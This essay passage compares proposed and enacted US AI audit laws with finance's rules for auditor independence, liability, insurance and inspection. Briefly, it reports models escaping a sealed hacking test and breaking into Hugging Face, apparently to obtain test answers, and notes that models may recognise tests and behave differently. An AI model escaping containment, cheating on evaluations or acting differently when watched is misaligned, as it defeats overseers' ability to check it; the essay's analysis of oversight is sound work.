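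California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law. The law covers all kinds of AI systems, but it doesn't require any company to have an audit.

AB 1405 has more specific independence rules than the Illinois act. A registered auditor may not evaluate anything it materially designed, developed or operated for the client. A rule like this would have stopped Andersen from auditing the Raptors after advising on their structure. The law also bans business and employment ties that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, but a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one.

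Legislators weakened one rule before passing the law. Earlier drafts included a cooling-off period, which barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit", so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the client days later. Of finance's time limits, the cooling-off period has the best evidence behind it.

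A longer ban might have deterred some of the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can still adopt further independence standards, so it could bring the ban back. The law kept a limit on moves from clients to audit firms. A firm can't assign someone to a client's audit if that person had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

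The agency will rely on complaints to find bad auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and the law protects an auditor's employees who do. This could help someone like Carl Bass, whose objections stayed inside Andersen. The agency may investigate a complaint, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. But complaints are unlikely to expose an auditor who quietly did too little work, since the client has no reason to object and outsiders may never see the report. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client but doesn't require either of them to publish it.

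Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that one of them broke the law, it must refer the matter to the state's accountancy board. These provisions may attract accounting firms to the market, which know how to gather and document evidence. They would also bring their profession's habits, including its reliance on fees from clients.

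The second law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are state-approved private bodies that assess AI risks. By January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each year the IVO must report its methods and any relevant changes to its funding to the agency and the legislature.

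SB 813 does not require any company to use an IVO. An early version gave developers a strong incentive to do so, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a model certified by an approved body took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but not conclusive. Dropping the presumption reduced the pressure on IVOs to be lenient, because a developer has more reason to shop for a lenient auditor when certification protects it in court.

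Connecticut has kept a version of that incentive. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a pilot there that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in late July that SB 813 had failed. The bill became law six weeks later, without the liability shield he criticised.

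### The FRONTIER bill

The federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with five members from both parties. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

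The bill has two levels of audit. A developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. The terms are almost the same as in Illinois, except that the framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write those requirements and license IVOs.

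Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including those for models used only inside the company. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

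This is a more useful question than whether a developer kept its promises, but much harder to answer. An IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from a digital rights group, notes that it is still hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts, so a biased verdict would be hard to recognise. In the experiment with former Andersen staff, the imagined employer influenced auditors in this kind of case, where the rules gave no clear answer.

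The bill would limit some of the ways finance's clients influenced their examiners. The IVO would have to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't formally ask for changes before the regulator saw it. The IVO and the developer could still discuss the findings informally while the report was being written. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its access, so the regulator would find out if a developer delayed documents as Wirecard did with KPMG.

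The IVO would also have to report some findings between its six-monthly reports. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is the closest thing to Gujarat's back-checks in any of the AI laws. But the Gujarat back-checks were random, and independent colleges did them. The bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments. It also doesn't require a different IVO to do them, so an IVO could end up repeating its own assessment, which it would have an obvious reason to confirm.

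If the bill passes, it could replace the Illinois audits before the first one happens. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, says the bill would stop states from imposing new third-party audit obligations on frontier developers, and names the Illinois act among its targets. Some companies would then face no audit. For example, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue could fall under the Illinois act but would be exempt from the federal audit if it had spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

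### How the rules compare with finance's

The last column of this table gives the American rules for auditors of listed companies.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER bill (IVOs) | US listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Developer | Left to the client | Any company that wants an IVO | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Independent directors |
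| Who pays | Developer; not by result | Client may pay a reasonable fee | Assessed company may pay; not by result | Not stated, but the developer hires the IVO | Company |
| Other services | No financial interest in each other | Auditor can't audit its own work | Agency will set conflict criteria | Regulator will set conflict rules | Many banned |
| Rotation | None | None | None | None | Partners only, after five or seven years |
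| Cooling-off | None | During the audit only; 12 months for staff arriving from the client | None | None in the bill | One year for jobs overseeing financial reporting |
| Auditor's liability | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule | Immune, with one narrow exception | Most investors must prove intent or extreme recklessness |
| Inspection | None | After complaints | IVO reports yearly; agency can suspend it | Regulator can see files and order repeats | PCAOB, every year or every three years |
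| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Auditor's registration details | Criteria for approving IVOs | Summary and redacted report | Auditor's opinion |

The lack of a rotation requirement matters least, since there is little evidence that changing audit firms improves audits. Requiring developers to change auditors by a deadline might even do harm in a field with so few auditors, because each new auditor would have to learn how the developer works.

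The lack of regular inspection is a bigger gap, because the evidence for inspection is better than the evidence for rotation or bans on consulting. Only the FRONTIER bill gives a regulator clear access to an examiner's supporting materials whenever it asks, and even that bill doesn't require the regulator to check them regularly. Under the Illinois act, a developer's auditor could do poor work for years without anyone reading its files.

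After Enron, Congress required listed companies to let their independent directors choose the auditor. None of the AI laws requires this of developers. Unlike a listed company, a developer could also replace its auditor without disclosing any disagreements between them, although readers might notice the new auditor's name on the next report.

The FRONTIER bill leaves much of this to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, and could use them to restrict consulting or job moves. IVO applicants would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, although AI developers would be their main clients. The bill bars making the yearly compliance auditor's pay depend on the audit's result but has no such ban for IVOs, so the regulator would have to add one.

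### Immunity for licensed verifiers

Under the bill, only people who were seriously physically injured, or representatives of the injured or dead, could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. They would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused the harm. They would get no access to the IVO's files until it had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. American investors face a similar obstacle when they sue auditors.

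The protection is broader than EY's in Germany, where the cap on damages did not cover intentional wrongdoing. An American IVO could knowingly approve false test results, and if the model then caused $2 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the victims could recover nothing from the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. The IVO's main penalty would be losing its licence.

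There is a reasonable argument for some protection from liability, because one catastrophe could cost far more than a small evaluator could pay, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without protection, the best-qualified organisations might not apply for licences. Rating agencies escaped a new liability in 2010 by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings, and a law that requires developers to hire an IVO could give IVOs similar power.

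This explains why legislators might limit damages for honest mistakes or negligence, but not why they would protect an IVO that lies. Full liability for deliberate falsehoods would cost an honest IVO little, though it might still face some unfounded suits. In the incentive model from finance, the immunity removes most of the legal part of L, the examiner's loss if somebody exposes a false report. The threat of losing the licence would then have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

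### Would competing verifiers be strict enough?

Supporters of IVOs accept that developers would pay them. In the "regulatory markets" that the scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed, developers have to buy oversight from private regulators, while the government licenses them and holds them to public safety standards. As Weil summarises the reasoning, officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do and rules fixed in law go out of date quickly, whereas private verifiers could hire the experts, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

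Weil thinks competition would instead lead IVOs to relax their standards. A developer would look for the most lenient IVO, as banks did when they shopped for ratings, and the others would have to match it to keep business. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes a similar objection to New York's frontier law, and predicts that conflict-of-interest rules will not remove the bias as long as developers choose their assessors.

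Fathom, a nonprofit that drafts model legislation for IVOs, answers that the government would set one public standard and hold every IVO to it. Fathom praised the FRONTIER bill for letting the government revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". On this view, IVOs would compete to find better ways of meeting the standard, and any that competed by being lenient would soon go out of business.

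The evidence from credit ratings favours Weil's view of how competition works when clients choose who assesses them, since Moody's and S&P became more lenient when clients could turn to a rival. But a regulator that had to approve every IVO's methods could reject lenient ones, which the SEC could not do with rating agencies.

Gujarat is a better test of whether the threat of losing a licence is enough. Under its old system, auditors could lose their certificates for false reports, but the threat had little effect because hardly anyone checked. The PCAOB's record is more encouraging for Fathom, because audits improved where it could inspect, even though companies still paid their auditors. These cases suggest that licensing can work if the regulator regularly examines audits, and that it does little otherwise.

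An IVO may also have too few clients for the threat of losing its licence to be strong. Suppose it has two, each worth $50 million in future profit, and an honest report has a 50% chance of losing one of them, for an expected cost of $25 million. If a false report is exposed, the IVO loses its licence and both clients, worth $100 million. The false report is therefore more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. An IVO with 100 such clients would have $5 billion at stake, so honesty would be more profitable if the chance of exposure were above 0.5%. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so most IVOs would be closer to the first case unless they also assessed many other AI companies.

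Waiting for approved models to fail is a slow way to judge a verifier's work. Suppose models approved by a careful IVO have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and models approved by a careless one have a 3% chance. After five years, the careful IVO has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 86% chance. The regulator would learn more from near misses, which the bill requires developers to report within 72 hours, and from repeating assessments before anything goes wrong.

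Weil also argues that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would have much less need to hire private ones. This seems too strong, because the PCAOB inspects only a sample of audits, which takes far fewer people than auditing every company. A regulator could similarly repeat a few important AI tests or pay somebody else to do so. It would still need people who could tell a weak test from a strong one, and it would be competing with developers and IVOs to hire them.

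Even a regulator that caught a bad IVO might hesitate to close it. If only two or three IVOs had licences, closing one could leave a large developer without an assessor. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with KPMG in 2005. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after certain findings, such as a misleading plan or the loss of the IVO's independence, but an official who didn't want to revoke it could avoid making the finding. Congress's audit office would have to report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they seem, so legislators would at least have warning of a shortage.

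The revocation rules could also make IVOs too cautious. An IVO whose approved model turned out to be unsafe could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and could show that the model was unsafe because the developer hadn't made the fix. The safest course for an IVO would be to list every possible weakness and recommend fixing them all, but the regulator would struggle to tell which of 200 warnings mattered. Rating agencies seem to have become similarly overcautious after the Dodd-Frank Act.

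## Which of finance's rules could keep AI auditors trustworthy?

Regulators wrote finance's rules for accounting firms with thousands of trained staff and hundreds of clients. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and few people are qualified to audit the models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier models. An auditor that offends one developer may therefore lose much of its work, and a developer that has to change auditors may struggle to find another.

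AI auditors also have no settled standard for how much evidence is enough, so a lenient verdict can pass for an honest difference of opinion. A false verdict may stay hidden for years, and if the model causes harm, people may not trace the harm to the model. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malicious code.

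Accounts don't change when an auditor reads them, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, or find a way to cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test of their hacking skills, which it had run with their safeguards switched off. They broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A model like this could mislead even an auditor with no ties to the developer, and could cause more damage than any auditor could pay for.

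### Paying auditors from a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million.

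Five developers paying only the lower amount would raise $50 million a year. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. At $1 million each, the fund could pay for ten of the deeper audits per developer every year, so the supply of qualified auditors would limit the number of audits long before money did.

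A fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with the next contract, but the developer could still deny access to a strict one. If contributions were voluntary, it could also stop paying after a harsh report. The fund would work much better if developers were required to pay into it and the auditors it appoints had a legal right of access. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do with their clients.

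Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the fund's initial money and that an independent nonprofit run it with advice from industry and civil society. Developers can give useful advice on security, but if they also had a vote on appointments, they could still choose their auditors, as a group instead of individually.

Random assignment, which worked in Gujarat, would need some adjustment because an expert on biological weapons may know little about hacking. The fund could choose at random from the groups qualified for each part of an audit. With only two or three such groups, a developer could often guess which one would be chosen, but it couldn't influence the choice. The fund would still have to check the auditors' work. The Gujarat reform included back-checks and bonuses for accuracy, and the published plan for AI has neither.

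Taxpayers could pay for some of the work instead. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine settings, including aircraft safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and the information sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that governments take part directly in the AI tests that need the deepest access to a model, and leave most other audits to private firms under public oversight. The comparison describes how existing systems work and doesn't show that the public ones work better. The paper suggests that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees to do its share, about as many people as the whole field had in January 2026.

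### Fee limits, rotation and job moves

Rules in other fields typically treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients and no other income would get 20% from each. It would need seven to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers that want an audit. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could also take on smaller AI companies as clients. Another option is for a common fund to pay the auditor, though the auditor would then depend on the fund.

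Rotation works less well in such a small market. Suppose five developers share four qualified auditors. An auditor must leave after three years and can't return for another four. It also can't audit a developer it has recently advised. All five developers now have to change auditors.

| Developer | Auditor that must leave | Auditor before that, still barred | Recent advisers | Auditors still eligible |
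|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | None | 3 or 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 | None |
| D | 4 | None | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Developer C has no eligible auditor, although none of the four auditors has done anything wrong. Developers A and E can use only auditor 4, which may not have enough staff for both. If auditors had to wait only three years before returning to a client, C could use auditor 4 again. If auditors 1 and 2 had never sold C any advice, it could choose either of them.

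If advising a developer disqualifies an auditor from that developer's next audit, the developer could exclude a strict auditor by hiring it for a small piece of advice. Banning auditors from selling advice to any frontier developer would be better, since it would keep more of them eligible. Auditors would lose some income, which a common fund could replace.

Koivula and Tlaie want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period. The evidence for rotating audit firms is weak, so rotating the people makes more sense. For example, METR could replace two of its six staff at Anthropic every year, so that nobody stayed longer than three years but most of the team always knew the company.

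A cooling-off period would work for AI auditors if it were short and applied mainly to lead auditors. People in this field often change sides. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California should check developers' claims, one contributor to the report had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and make everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Lead auditors leaving to join a developer could also face a waiting period, and the fund could pay them during it so that the rule didn't put people off the job.

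### Penalties when damages run out

As with audit firms, raising damages beyond what an evaluator can pay does not deter it further. Developers have more money, but Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that the same limit applies to them once the damages would bankrupt them and exhaust their insurance. The article cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no company could pay for an AI disaster on that scale.

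Lawsuits can also discourage honest reports. A developer whose share price fell after an unfavourable report could sue the auditor at once, whereas the victims of a false report could sue only after the harm happened. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They would not protect auditors unconditionally, because that could leave harms for which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay. Their version would cover an honest mistake but not a lie, unlike the near-total immunity in the FRONTIER bill.

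A regulator can take away an auditor's licence after a routine check, before the model has hurt anyone, so this penalty doesn't depend on the size of the harm. But an auditor with only two clients has little future business to lose, and the regulator might hesitate to close one of the few auditors available. Penalties for individuals avoid both problems. Suppose a lead auditor expects to lose $50,000 in future pay by giving a developer bad news, and a ban from the profession would cost them $1 million. They are then better off financially reporting the bad news if the chance of being caught hiding it is above 5%.

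A regulator can ban an individual auditor only if it knows who was responsible for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, citing evidence that a similar requirement improved financial audits. Auditors should be banned for lying or for claiming to have run tests they didn't run. If they could also be banned for judgments that turned out to be wrong, few people would take the job while the standards are so unsettled.

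### Letting insurers commission the checks

Weil would have auditors work for insurers instead of AI developers, much as Ronen proposed for company accounts. Developers would have to buy liability insurance. Insurers would either assess the developers or hire experts to do it, and would have to pay for harm from any danger they missed. An insurer could also refuse to continue a developer's cover until the developer fixed a problem.

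In some industries, insurers already inspect the companies they insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, but he sets out the conditions under which insurance makes an industry less careful. One is that the insured company takes more risks because somebody else will pay.

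The scheme also needs clear liability law, because an insurer has nothing to pay if the developer isn't liable. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

The main practical objection is that insurers lack data on AI accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurers, who relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore often saved little. Cyber insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

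Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers have priced new dangers well with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers' figure was roughly right. But reactors change slowly, and Trout agrees that the speed of AI development is a real difficulty.

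The government could help by making insurers estimate the losses from possible AI disasters, as AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes. The US terrorism insurance programme already asks them to do this for imagined attacks, such as a bomb that destroys much of a port. The exercise would give insurers a better idea of what an AI disaster might cost, though not of how likely one is.

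Insurers also compete for clients, so developers could shop for a lenient insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires because they feared more accurate checks would upset customers. Trout adds that an insurer has less reason to make a client safer if a rival can then win that client with a lower premium. He would therefore limit mandatory cover to catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its policyholders). He would also ban developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary that covers only its parent, since the developer would in effect be hiring its own examiner.

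In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so would want the others strictly checked. But the developers would again own the body that hires their auditors. Trout argues that no single company would control the mutual's board. That protects against one developer bending the rules for itself, but not against all of them agreeing that the checks are too expensive.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest problem. A CSIS study sponsored by Fathom cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Suppose a policy pays at most that amount, and a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $30,000, so the insurer would lose money by spending $1 million on a test for that danger.

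Larger policies would help somewhat. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. CSIS describes a proposal in which private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million of a disaster, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would backstop both. Even tens of billions is a small fraction of $16 trillion.

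Weil accepts that on the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover. He also argues that the same precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic risks, and gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. An insurer that required better containment of models to avoid small claims might also prevent a disaster. His argument seems right for containment and security, but an insurer would have less reason to look for a danger that could appear only in a catastrophe.

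Insurance is therefore a promising way to pay for checks on ordinary harms, but it can't replace a publicly supervised audit of the worst ones. It also wouldn't remove the personal ties in such a small field. When AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani co-wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), he was on the board of METR, where he had been chief operating officer.

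### An overseer for the auditors

Inspection is the finance remedy with the best evidence behind it, and it may suit AI even better. If five developers each had two major audits a year, an overseer could examine all ten, whereas the PCAOB inspects only a small share of a large firm's audits. KPMG used stolen inspection lists to improve the audits it knew inspectors would read. An overseer that read every AI audit file would have no such list to leak, though it would have to keep secret which tests it planned to repeat.

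Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. A government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could revoke an auditor's accreditation. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with developers for staff. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint them. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they might benefit from more auditing, but they would also have to follow these rules.

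The paper also proposes standard contracts and public registers of auditors' financial ties. Disclosure would let outsiders see a conflict of interest, but it wouldn't tell them whether the conflict had affected the verdict. The AI Assurance Levels are more informative because they show readers how much an auditor took on trust. The higher levels have stricter rules on independence as well as deeper access:

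| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape notice | Main independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for weeks or a few months | Deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts |
| 2 | Spends months repeating some company tests and interviewing staff | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods and income from several sources |
| 3 | Monitors the company for years, with access to all models | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Somebody other than the developer pays |
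| 4 | Checks continuously, using several teams and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Government is probably involved |

The weakest rules apply at level 1, where the auditor relies most on what the developer says. That is acceptable for a quick check, but the public could easily mistake a level 1 report for a guarantee, as many investors do with a clean audit opinion.

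An overseer can check whether an auditor did the work it described, but the auditor's judgment is harder to check without an agreed standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest one measure of audit quality, which is how often two auditors agree when given the same evidence. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, since both could make the same mistake. But if they often disagreed, readers would know not to put much weight on one auditor's verdict.

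The overseer would also need penalties that it could realistically use. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors separately for specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An overseer could then suspend a group from biological testing after careless work but let it continue its other audits, which would be easier than closing the group.

### Checking more and trusting less

Repeating an AI test is much easier than repeating the audit of a multinational company. A second auditor with the same access can run the same questions on the same version of the model. If the tests to be repeated were chosen at random, this would work like the back-checks used in Gujarat. Scores vary by chance, so the overseer would have to decide in advance how large a difference should count against the first auditor. Repetition would catch an invented or selectively reported result, but not a model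 that behaved well both times because it recognised the tests.

Auditors can also get evidence directly from its source, as EY should have done with Wirecard's bank. An auditor could collect records from the developer's servers instead of reading a summary, and check that customers are using the same model it tested. Records of computing power use could reveal a large training run the developer hadn't mentioned. Brundage and colleagues warn that small omissions are much harder to find, since someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They suggest rewarding employees who report such omissions.

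For some narrow facts, cryptography could replace trust in the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing it. The developer would first publish a tamper-evident fingerprint of its model. It could then prove that the model with that fingerprint got a certain score on an agreed test, without showing anyone the weights. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried another method, in which secure hardware protects both the model and the test questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

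Even with these methods, people must decide which dangers to test for, whether a test resembles real use, and how much risk the public should accept. A proof can show that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests in a test, but a person has to judge whether it would refuse them outside the test and whether 99% is enough. Because the evidence won't settle such questions, an auditor's ties to a developer can most easily influence the answers, as the imagined employer did in the experiment with former Andersen staff. Better technology would therefore reduce the number of judgments that depend on an auditor's independence, but the most important ones would remain.
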